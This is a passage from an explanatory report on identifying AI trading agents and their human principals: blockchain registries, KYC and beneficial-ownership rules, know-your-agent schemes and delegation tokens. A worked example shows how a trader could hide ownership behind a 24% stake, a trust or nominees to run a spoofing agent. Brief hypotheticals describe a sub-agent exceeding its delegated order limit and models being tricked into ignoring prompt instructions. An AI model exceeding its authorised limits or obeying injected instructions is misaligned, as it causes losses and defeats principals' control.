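A decentralised alternative is already in use. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public register of agents on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. The draft gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and left users to check that the domain was the agent's. In the later text of the standard (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*), each agent is a digital token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent and can transfer it. Registration requires no legal name, and one version of the registration command takes no information.

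The register opened on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid file listing at least one address where others could reach the agent. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction had registered 182 of them.

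The standard also includes a register of ratings so that agents can build a reputation. It forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as taking part in coordinated Sybil behaviour. On Base, 87% of rated agents had no valid rating left once these reviewers' ratings were removed. Some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent, but Douceur's results give reason to expect behaviour like this, and the standard itself says that Sybil attacks remain possible. Many registered agents have no ratings at all. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 238,206 identities on BNB Smart Chain and only about one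 rating for every 20 of them.

An ERC-8004 identity can be traced to a wallet, but the standard doesn't ensure that the wallet can be traced to a person. An investigator might identify the owner if they bought cryptocurrency from a company that verifies its customers' identities. A venue that banned the identity token would achieve very little, since the owner could register another at once.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which follow a World Wide Web Consortium standard, have the same limitation. Anyone can create one from a cryptographic key, and whoever controls the private key can prove that the identifier is theirs. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. Suzuki notes that a DID doesn't determine what software acts under the key.

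A DID can lead to a legal person if someone trustworthy vouches for the connection. Ana's bank could issue a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that a certain DID belongs to her company. Ramil and colleagues include a broadly similar, separate layer that binds each agent to a human principal for a limited time.

They also argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to agents that people can copy and retire at machine speed. This is a fair point about the agents' own identifiers, which software could create freely. But the exchange can collect a fine only because the bank checked Ana's identity, so the arrangement still depends on a trusted issuer.

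### What agent IDs could reveal about people

Even an ID without a name can expose a lot about its user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares ordinary web browsing with an agent's instructions. Browsing records might show that a woman visited several airline websites, while her agent's instructions might show that she needed a cheap flight that suited a medical condition and would get her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If different services could match her agents' identifiers, they could piece together much of her life.

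Pairwise identifiers are one answer to this, because they make the matching harder. Another, from Flanagan, is that a service may need to know only that an agent has authority to do something, not who granted that authority. A shop selling alcohol, for example, needs to know that the buyer is old enough but doesn't need a name.

SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* (2026) criticises two designs that would make agents easy to trace. In one, a single platform records every user, agent and transaction. In the other, agents reveal their principal to every service they use, which lets all those services track the principal. SpruceID proposes instead that agents carry credentials from several issuers and show only what each situation requires. Banks or other regulated intermediaries would hold the link to the principal and reveal it only under defined conditions, such as a lawful request. SpruceID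 sells digital identity systems to governments, so it has a commercial interest in this proposal, but its criticism of the two alternatives seems right.

Escrow still leaves a database that someone can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers might steal such records and that overreaching governments might force providers to reveal their users. Requiring legal process is a good safeguard where courts are independent, but a government whose courts do what it wants could use a registry of agents to find dissidents. No technical feature of the proposals fully solves this problem.

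Designers can limit where agents need IDs. Hadfield and colleagues, Chan and colleagues and SpruceID all want stricter requirements for riskier activities, and SpruceID sees no need for an agent that is only reading a public website to identify anyone. The extra loss of privacy would be fairly small for futures trading, since brokers already know their customers' names, but much greater if people needed a registered agent to search for a doctor or read the news.

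Chan and colleagues also worry that services might use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse some of them, for instance because their activity resembles that of fraudsters. And if most agents carry IDs, people who don't want one may be unable to do much without it. Hadfield and colleagues add that people who don't use agents at all may have to keep proving that they are human. Collecting less data would reduce the first problem but not the other two.

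Privacy also conflicts with expulsion. If identifiers stop two exchanges from matching their records, one cannot learn that the other has expelled Ana, even though being expelled elsewhere is an offence under the CME's rules. A registry could answer yes or no, without giving a name, when an exchange asks whether another market has banned an agent's principal. But it would have to keep a record of everyone's bans, and a mistake could shut an innocent trader out of every market that consulted the registry. Traders would need a way to see and challenge their own entries.

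## What customer checks and beneficial-ownership rules reveal and miss

An exchange that wants to know who is behind Ana's second company doesn't have to wait for a registry of agents, because the company's broker already has a file on it. Banks and brokers must verify who their customers are, a duty called KYC (know your customer). Governments introduced it to stop criminals from moving money anonymously, not to keep banned traders out of markets. KYC usually reveals the account holder's name. It less reliably reveals a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, and it reveals almost nothing about who instructs an agent.

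### What a broker checks

The main American rules come from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) divides the work into four parts. For Ana's second company, the broker would have to:

1. collect the company's name, address and tax number, and verify them, for instance against its registration papers
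2. identify the company's beneficial owners and verify their identities
3. understand what the company wants the account for
4. watch the account, report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, and update the file when the risk justifies it.

The check on beneficial owners is the newest customer check. Until May 2018, federal rules let an American broker open an account for a company without finding out which people owned it.

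The broker now records each owner's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a social security or passport number. It gets these details from whoever opens the account, who need not be an owner. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the broker can accept a photocopy of a driving licence from an owner it never meets.

A photocopied licence can show that Ana's cousin exists, but not that she owns or runs the company. The broker may rely on what the company says about who owns and runs it, unless the broker knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on that information. The broker has no duty to investigate the ownership structure independently.

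If the CME told the second company's broker that the company's trades closely matched those of a banned firm, the broker would have reason to doubt the form and would probably have to ask the company again. The company might give the same answer, but it would then be repeating a false statement during an investigation.

Monitoring is less likely to help, because Ana's second company would presumably tell the broker that it trades futures for short-term profit, which is what the agent does. By contrast, a company that opened an account to hedge its wheat crop would stand out if it began placing and cancelling orders for 500 contracts every few minutes. Reports of suspicious activity are also confidential and go to FinCEN, so the exchange may never hear of them.

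### Which venues have to check

FinCEN's rule on beneficial owners applies to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and the two main kinds of futures broker. It doesn't apply to the CME, which depends on the brokers' files. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* lets a clearing member rely on another regulated firm's check if that firm certifies every year that it is doing the work, so one broker's mistake can spread to the firms that rely on it.

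American crypto exchanges generally register as money services businesses. They must run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions, but FinCEN's rule on identifying the beneficial owners of corporate customers doesn't cover them. Many ask corporate customers about their owners anyway. In the EU, crypto exchanges have the same basic anti-money-laundering duties as banks, including identifying beneficial owners.

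Amazon and eBay check sellers under separate laws with weaker ownership requirements. AI companies have no general know-your-customer duty when they sell access to a model. Decentralised exchanges, programs that let people trade directly from their own crypto wallets, typically don't check their users.

### Three versions of the ownership test

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering, and countries write their own laws to meet it. EU Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. All three tests use a 25% ownership threshold, but they treat control differently.

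| | American rule | FATF standard | EU regulation from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 25% or more | Each country sets a threshold, at most 25% | 25% or more, with a lower figure possible for risky types of company |
| Control | One person with significant responsibility for running the company | Whoever controls the company by other means, if ownership doesn't settle the matter | Everyone who controls the company, including through relatives or nominees |
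| If nobody qualifies | Doesn't arise, since the company must always name one manager | A senior manager | The senior managers, recorded as managers and not as owners |

A nominee is someone who holds shares or a directorship on another person's behalf. FinCEN prohibits a company from naming a nominee as its beneficial owner, but the company decides whom to name.

Splitting a stake among several companies doesn't hide it under any of these tests, because the pieces are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. She counts as owning 36⅔%, so the customer must name her.

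### How Ana stays below 25%

Suppose Ana owns 60% of a holding company and her brother owns the other 40%. The holding company owns 40% of Ana's second trading company, and three friends each own 20% of the trading company directly. Ana's cousin is the trading company's director.

| Person | Calculation | Share of the trading company | Does the American form name them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% × 40% | 24% | No |
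| Her brother | 40% × 40% | 16% | No |
| Each friend | Held directly | 20% | No |
| Her cousin | No shares | 0% | Yes, as the manager |

Nobody owns as much as 25% of the company, so the only name on the form is the cousin's. If Ana bought one more percentage point from a friend, the company would have to name her too.

The American control test identifies Ana only if she is the one who actually runs the company. FinCEN expects the company to name a senior official responsible for how the business operates. If the cousin merely signs what Ana sends her, the company should name Ana. But if both women run it, the company can name either, because the test requires only one person.

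Under the EU regulation, Ana would count as a beneficial owner even if she had no role in management. She controls the holding company because she owns more than half of it, and the holding company owns more than 25% of the trading company. That is enough, even though multiplying the percentages gives only 24%. This is a better rule, since Ana decides how the holding company votes its entire 40%.

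Ana can evade the test with a 24% stake only by giving up most of the money or lying. If her brother and friends really own their shares, they are entitled to 76% of the profits, which leaves her $4,800 of the $20,000 a day that the agent makes by spoofing. If they have secretly agreed to pass the money back to her, they are nominees and she is the true owner of almost everything. The form would then be false, because the American rule covers ownership through any "contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise".

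Ana could avoid that choice by putting all the shares into a trust with a lawyer as trustee and herself as beneficiary. Under the American rule, if a trust owns 25% or more of a company, the beneficial owner is the trustee. The form would correctly name the lawyer and the cousin, and Ana would be entitled to all the profits. A careful broker might ask who benefits from the trust, but this part of the rule doesn't require it to. Under the EU regulation, the people who set up a trust and those who benefit from it generally count as beneficial owners alongside the trustee.

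Ana could also own no shares and charge the company 90% of its trading profits for the use of her agent. The American test is based on equity, so a genuine service fee probably wouldn't make her an owner. Such arrangements could become common for innocent reasons, because developers of profitable agents will want to license them.

### America's abandoned ownership register

For a short time, American companies also had to report their owners to the government. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, and reporting started in January 2024. Its control test was broader than the brokers' test because a company had to report everyone with substantial control over it. If Ana directed the second company, it would have had to report her even with a 24% stake.

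Federal courts suspended the requirement and reinstated it several times over the following winter. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and published an interim rule exempting them (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026)). A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state may still have to report, and they needn't report American owners. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. A federal appeals court upheld the act itself in December 2025, and a request for Supreme Court review was pending as of August. A future government could therefore bring the register back, though it would have to collect the data again.

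The register would not have solved the CME's problem, because companies filled in the reports themselves and an exchange could not simply search them. But the CFTC could have used the register in an investigation, and Ana would have had to lie to a federal agency as well as to a broker. Now the broker's form is often the only record of who owns an American company.

Brokers must still identify a company's owners, but since February 2026 they need to do so only when the company opens its first account with them. They must repeat the check only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answers or if their own risk procedures call for it. This saves honest companies a lot of pointless paperwork, but it also makes an old company with an existing account more attractive to someone like Ana, who could buy the company and might not face another check for some time.

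On 17 November FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that institutions may ask about immigration status where other risks warrant it, and would stop them from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a social security number. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. None of these changes would lower the 25% threshold or make brokers investigate what companies tell them about ownership.

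### Can an agent be a customer?

Under the current American rule, an AI agent cannot be a customer, because corporate customers are defined as companies, partnerships and similar entities, and individual customers are humans. A company whose agent made every decision would still have to name one human who manages it. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) adds that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating authority over payments to software that isn't a legal person.

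Most venues therefore treat the account holder as the customer and the agent as the customer's tool. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, puts each agent in a sub-account of a user's existing account. The user decides how much money to put there, and the agent can't withdraw it to an outside address (Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*). Finance Magnates counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live accounts in the first half of 2026, and all of them kept the agents' money separate.

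This approach needs no new law and always gives the exchange someone to fine. But the KYC file doesn't change when the customer connects an agent. If the cousin opens an account and then enters the account's key into software that Ana controls, the broker's file still shows only the cousin.

An AI provider or a registry could also verify the identity of the deployer, the person or firm that starts the agent, before the agent can trade. Like agent IDs, this check could connect Ana's two companies, but she could avoid this by having her cousin deploy one of the agents. The check would also be hard to enforce on agents that start other agents, since a single instruction can produce dozens in a minute.

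The most ambitious option is to keep a file on each agent, with a record of its past behaviour alongside the kind of profile that the registry proposed in August would hold. This would help venues limit an agent that had caused trouble before, but the agent's owner could create another with a blank file.

For now, it is probably most sensible for the broker to keep the account holder as the customer and record in the customer's file which agent has access and who deployed it. The broker could then ask, for example, why an agent deployed by a stranger has access to a retired teacher's account.

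### Agents with their own crypto wallets

All three approaches depend on someone who can refuse to open an account or start an agent. A self-custodied crypto wallet doesn't require an account. It is essentially a private key that controls the funds at the matching blockchain address, and anyone can generate one without showing identification.

An agent can hold such a key itself. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a language model either controls the private key directly or has authority to sign transactions with it. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground for agents that trade with each other. In regulated finance, an agent must open an account and pass KYC checks before it can trade, whereas a blockchain program accepts valid transactions from any address.

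Suppose Ana puts $50,000 of cryptocurrency into a wallet and leaves an agent to trade it on a decentralised exchange. The blockchain shows the trades publicly, but nobody has recorded her name. The operators of the exchange's website might block the wallet's address, but the agent could move the money to a new address.

As with agents registered on a blockchain, investigators' best chance is usually a company such as Coinbase that checked Ana's identity when she bought or sold cryptocurrency. The EU requires crypto companies to check whether a self-custodied wallet belongs to their customer when a transfer to or from it exceeds €1,000. Investigators can only use these checks if they can follow the money between the wallets, and people can make that difficult by using services that mix many users' funds.

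In November the American regulator FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have made financial institutions collect identifying details for much smaller cross-border transfers, and would have applied the same requirement to cryptocurrency (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). The proposal wouldn't have identified an agent trading purely from its own wallet, because it applied only to financial institutions.

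An agent could also avoid cashing out by spending its profits directly on data or computing power. Mao and colleagues describe x402, a protocol started by Coinbase that lets agents make such payments over the web. This would leave no bank transfer for investigators to find. The amounts involved still seem small. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for agent-to-agent transactions on one platform, Virtuals, that had no escrow or verification. KYC was of little use against such wallets even before AI agents existed, and it is hard to see how any customer check could work where there is no customer relationship.

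### Know Your Agent

Many companies now promote Know Your Agent (KYA), which has become a loose label for checks on which agent is acting, who is behind it and what it may do. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) credits the phrase to Chaffer, who used it in 2025 for a scheme to identify agents on blockchain-based networks.

In April 2026 MetaComp, a Singapore financial company, launched a know-your-agent (KYA) framework that covers an agent's identity, permissions, monitoring and accountability from deployment to retirement (Blockhead's *Singapore's MetaComp Rolls Out AI Agent Governance Framework for Financial Institutions, Regulators* (2026)). MetaComp (2026) invited other firms and regulators to adopt it, and expanded its own agent services on the same day.

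Quadri's version is a free software package that takes a fingerprint of an agent's approved set-up, including its instructions, model and tools, and detects later changes. If an agent misbehaves while another agent is directing it, the software also counts this against the directing agent. Both features would help a bank supervise its own agents.

The records would be less useful to an exchange investigating Ana. Quadri's package is designed on the assumption that the firm running the agent is trustworthy and holds the key that protects the records. In the first version, only that firm can verify them. Ana could use the software to check that nobody else had tampered with her agent's log, but the exchange would still have to trust Ana.

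*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a simpler design for public services and established businesses. An organisation first checks the digital signature of whoever operates the agent, then whether the user's permission covers the requested action. It also sets its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user before any irreversible action. Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, stresses that this approach can't detect undeclared agents and that nobody can buy it as a single product.

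Many companies are trying to sell some part of know-your-agent (KYA) checks. Sumsub, which makes identity-checking software, added a KYA module in October for agents that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools (IT Finanzmagazin's *Sumsub KYA Update soll KI-Agenten kontrollierbarer machen* (2026)). Binance, which wants agents to trade on its exchange, has called for a five-layer KYA standard, according to Disrupts' *Binance proposes "Know Your Agent" framework for agentic finance*. Visa, the payments companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's blockchain business Kinexys have been running pilots (Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

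In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began working on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents, Gordon reports. Card networks earn fees on purchases, so they have a strong reason to make shops comfortable with agents that pay by card. This doesn't make their checks bad, but the companies mostly want to prevent fraud against shoppers, merchants and banks. A scheme built for that purpose could easily approve Ana's second agent, because it would be a genuine agent with valid permission from a real company.

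No regulator appears to have made KYA compulsory, though Singapore has come closest. The collaboration between Ant and the card networks runs through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. In July the authority and a group of financial firms published a white paper on safeguards for AI agents, described in Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper's framework is a non-binding proposal developed by industry.

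GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identification codes, wrote in August that policymakers and industry still needed to design and test frameworks for controlling payment agents. GLEIF would benefit if those frameworks used its codes, but its assessment seems fair.

### Rented, stolen and borrowed accounts

Even a perfect check when the account opens can't show who will use it later. The cousin might rent her account to Ana for $500 a month, or a hacker might steal an uninvolved customer's login. In both cases, the broker would have verified a real person other than the one instructing the agent.

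Renting an account is particularly easy with agents. A human trader who rents someone's account has to log in from an unfamiliar computer and trade at hours that may look odd. An agent is supposed to connect through an API key and can trade at any hour, so the account holder only has to send the renter the key.

Nobody seems to know how many trading accounts are secretly controlled by someone else. The best figures come from banking. In a 2024 analysis, FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports it received for 2021, or 42%, involved identity in some way, such as a criminal impersonating a customer. These were suspicions, and many concerned failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 25 firms had closed the accounts of about 194,000 suspected money mules between January 2022 and September 2023. Money mules let criminals move money through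 their accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding what they are doing.

The rate is probably lower for futures accounts, which are harder to open and require a deposit. But these figures show that criminals can find very large numbers of willing or careless account holders, even at banks with full KYC duties.

Setting up a company to hold the account is not difficult either. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by emailing more than 3,700 businesses that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Of the businesses that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers published the results in 2012, and many countries have tightened their rules since.

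Something close to Ana's scheme has already happened with human traders. Avalon FA, a foreign trading firm, let many traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, trade through its account at the American broker Lek Securities. In 2019 a New York jury found Avalon liable for manipulating share prices by layering, which is much the same as spoofing. One of the men behind Avalon had concealed his control of the firm, and the SEC identified him only after the trading had gone on for years.

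An exchange that finds a manipulative agent on someone's account should therefore block the account at once but be slower to fine its holder, who may be an innocent hacking victim rather than someone who knowingly rented the account to another person. The exchange can often tell which from login records and payments.

Payments might also lead to Ana. If the cousin sends her most of the company's profits every month, the cousin's bank can see the transfers but doesn't know that the money came from spoofing. The broker, which can see the trades, doesn't know what the cousin does with the money after withdrawing it. American law allows but doesn't require financial institutions to share suspicions about money laundering with each other, and ordinary-looking transfers between cousins give neither the bank nor the broker much reason to do so.

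## How an agent proves what it was authorised to do

Suppose the exchange does find Ana, and she says she had forbidden her agent to place orders for more than 20 contracts. Her broker can't confirm this. It knows only that the agent used the key she gave it, and an order with the right key looks the same whether she allowed it or not. A delegation credential would give the exchange better evidence of what she allowed. It is a signed, checkable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, and the agent presents it with its requests.

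Authentication means checking who someone is, authorisation means deciding what they may do, and delegation means passing on part of one's own authority. When a woman tries to withdraw money from her father's account, the bank authenticates her by looking at her passport, but it needs a letter from her father to know whether she may have the money.

Most agents carry no proof of what they were authorised to do. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. The rest let agents use credentials meant for people. A service can't tell which agent is using a shared key, or whether a person's credentials are being used by that person or by an agent.

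### What OAuth and OpenID Connect already do

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used method of letting one program into another without handing over a password. OAuth has existed for nearly two decades, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, and most people have used it without knowing, for instance to let an app read their calendar. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that needs a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In simplified form, it works like this:

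1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's login page.
2. She logs in there and agrees that the calendar may read her bookings.
3. The airline gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that works for reading bookings and nothing else.
4. The calendar presents the token whenever it wants an update, even if she is asleep.

The permissions attached to a token are called its scopes. If the traveller changes her mind, the airline can cancel the token without her needing a new password.

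OpenID Connect adds a way to find out who the user is. A company that the user already has an account with acts as the OpenID provider, as Google does with its "Sign in with Google" button. The provider checks the login and issues an ID token, a signed statement about the user that other websites can verify.

Both systems assume that a human is there to approve the request and that authority passes only once, from the person to one program. But an agent may act days after its user last logged in, and may ask other agents for help. Otsuka and colleagues describe a partial remedy from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that lists the user and the agent separately, so the service can detect that software is acting for a person.

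### The three tokens

South and colleagues would build a fuller version of this on top of the existing systems. Their framework uses three tokens:

| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the human user | The OpenID provider |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | Presumably the OpenID provider, where the user registers the agent |
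| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check for revocation | The user |

The references are hashes, which are short strings computed from a document. If anyone alters the document, its hash changes. The references stop an agent from combining Ana's delegation token with someone else's identity. The token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services should send their logs.

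Ana would log in to the OpenID provider, register her agent there and sign the delegation token. Her AI company could handle the registration in the background. When the agent sent an order, the broker would verify the signatures and hashes, check that the permission hadn't expired and that Ana hadn't withdrawn it, and compare the order with what she had allowed. If the broker kept the token, she couldn't later produce a more restrictive version from her own computer.

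A thief who copied the tokens might still be able to use them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft requires the agent to sign each request with a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

The framework may not prove who Ana is, because South and colleagues allow the ID token to rest on an email account, which anyone can open under any name. Ana's broker could easily fix this by acting as the OpenID provider itself, since it has already checked her identity.

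It's harder to be sure that Ana signed the delegation token. Few people manage their own signing keys, so an app would probably keep the key and use it when she pressed "approve". If her AI company runs that app, the signature shows only that the company's software recorded an approval. A company that wanted to blame its customer for an agent's mistake would then control the main evidence. In a dispute, it would matter a great deal whether the key was stored on Ana's phone or on the company's servers.

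The OpenID provider could also see every service that Ana's agent visits, which would weaken her privacy. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative or a supplement, because a service can check them without going through one central company.

### From a sentence to a limit

Ana would rather write a sentence than a computer program. But an instruction in a prompt is a poor safeguard, because the model may misread it or someone else may trick the model into ignoring it. South and colleagues therefore propose using a language model to translate the instruction into a structured rule, which Ana reviews and ordinary software enforces.

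South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which files an agent can open. Resources are easier to list and block, so they would rely mainly on resource limits. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent read and write files in a project's folders but not in the financial ones. The model turns this instruction into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. Even if someone later tricks the agent, it can't open the forbidden ones.

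Suppose Ana writes: "Trade March wheat, no more than 20 contracts, until Friday." The product and the deadline are easy to translate, apart from the hour on Friday. The number is harder, because it could mean at least three things:

- No single order may exceed 20 contracts.
- The company may never hold more than 20 contracts.
- The contracts it holds and its unfilled orders together may not exceed 20.

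Whether the limit would have stopped the spoofing depends on this choice. A limit on holdings would not have stopped any of it, because the company never held the 500 contracts its agent offered to buy. A limit on single orders would have made the agent split the 500 into 25 orders of 20. Only the third version would have prevented spoofing at that scale, and someone who has never heard of spoofing has no reason to choose it.

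Ana's review is therefore a weak check. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss translation errors, particularly in long rules, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing a rule that allows too much. Rules also go out of date. If Ana had asked for "the main wheat contract", the contract that phrase referred to would change every few months as traders moved on to the next delivery date.

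The broker could instead ask Ana to confirm anything unusual. This works for an occasional large order, but people who receive constant requests tend to approve them without reading them. She also could not approve orders that her agent places and cancels within a second.

### When a sub-agent exceeds the limit

Suppose Ana chooses the strict version. On Monday she signs a delegation token that lets her agent buy up to 20 contracts of March wheat, counting unfilled orders, until one o'clock on Friday. On Tuesday the agent passes half the job to another company's sub-agent and signs a second token, which lets the sub-agent buy up to 10 contracts by noon on Wednesday. The sub-agent sends the broker an order for 50.

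If the broker checks the tokens, it refuses the order and nobody loses anything. Suppose it doesn't check, the order trades, and the price falls by ten cents a bushel. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the company loses $25,000, of which $20,000 comes from the 40 contracts that nobody authorised. The records would then be useful against several parties:

| Record | What it helps to prove | Against whom |
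|---|---|---|
| Ana's token | She appointed this agent, with a limit of 20 | Ana, if she denies using an agent; anyone who says she set no limit |
| The agent's token for the sub-agent | The sub-agent had authority for only ten | The company running the sub-agent |
| The sub-agent's signed order | It asked for 50 | The company running the sub-agent |
| The broker's log | The tokens reached the broker before it accepted the order | The broker |

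Ana's company would probably still have to honour the trade with the seller, since the law generally treats software as its user's tool. But the company would have good evidence for recovering the $20,000 from the sub-agent's operator or possibly the broker, depending on its contracts with them. The records would help Ana less if the exchange accused her of poor supervision, because they show that she set a sensible limit but perhaps also that she didn't look at the account until Thursday.

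The blame shifts if Ana's own agent mistakenly signed a token for 50. In South and colleagues' design, the owner controls the agent's keys, so that signature would come from Ana's side. She would have to raise this with her provider, and the sub-agent's operator could fairly say that it had stayed within the authority it received.

To catch such errors early, South and colleagues suggest that the second agent send back a precise statement of its permissions, as it interprets them, for the user or the first agent to approve before work starts. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data, and the accounting agent confirms that it has read-only access to two columns of one dataset.

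The usual principle is that each step can narrow authority but never widen it. This isn't enough to enforce a limit on total quantity. Ana's agent could give three sub-agents permission to buy ten contracts each. Every token would be narrower than hers, and every sub-agent could stay within its own limit, yet together they could buy 30. The broker would have to keep a running total of the contracts bought under all tokens derived from Ana's.

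Brokers can't yet buy a system like this ready-made. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, explains that ordinary tokens have a fixed set of permissions and no built-in way for an outsider to verify that each delegation step narrowed them. Services also lack a common vocabulary. One broker's permission to "trade" might include cancelling orders while another's doesn't, and software can't determine which is narrower without definitions of both.

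### The IETF's work on delegation records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on reconstructing what happened. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

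Their draft would have every participant keep its own records, with a shared reference number to connect them. There are four types:

- Interaction records cover what the user asked for and approved.
- Action records cover what the agent did, as observed where the action took effect.
- Delegation records cover who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records cover each change in permission, including approvals, expiry and revocation.

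The last type is particularly useful because an agent's authority can change while it works. If Ana raised the limit to 30 on Wednesday morning and lowered it again in the afternoon, an investigator could find out what the limit was when a particular order arrived.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to keep the records because they don't trust the agent to report on itself. For important records, they also want an append-only public log to hold evidence that the records existed. The log can store just a hash, so Ana's trading instructions could stay private. But they say the design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across all the roles. If Ana ran the agent, the sub-agent and the record-keeping service, an exchange would again have to rely on the broker's log.

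This work is at a very early stage. The IETF declined a first request for a session on it in July, according to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to gauge whether there is enough interest to start a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the scope. Flanagan describes another discussion in San Francisco about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, a distinction engineers have evidently not applied very consistently.

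### Signed web traffic and card payments

Many bodies are writing standards for AI, but Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The schemes closest to everyday use also do rather different jobs, and a venue that confused them could easily mistake a software company for a principal.

Web Bot Auth, which the IETF has been developing since 2025, lets automated visitors sign their requests to websites. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a standard address on its site. The agent attaches a signature made with the matching secret key, along with the time and a pointer to the public key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. OpenAI adopted it early for the agent in ChatGPT.

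A signature is much better than the name in a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. If an agent's requests carried OpenAI's signature, Amazon would know that they came from OpenAI's systems, but not which customer had sent the agent or what that customer had permitted. Signing also works better for agents that run on a provider's servers than for those that run in the user's browser, because a user could extract a secret key from software on their own computer.

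Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. Visa keeps a directory of approved agents' keys, so a shop can check that an agent belongs to a company Visa has vetted. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent and to the cardholder's consent. The bank that issued the card needs to know who the cardholder is, but the shop doesn't.

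The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to a full delegation credential for a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for replacing passwords. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent first states its interpretation of the request. The user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs an "open" mandate containing the conditions.

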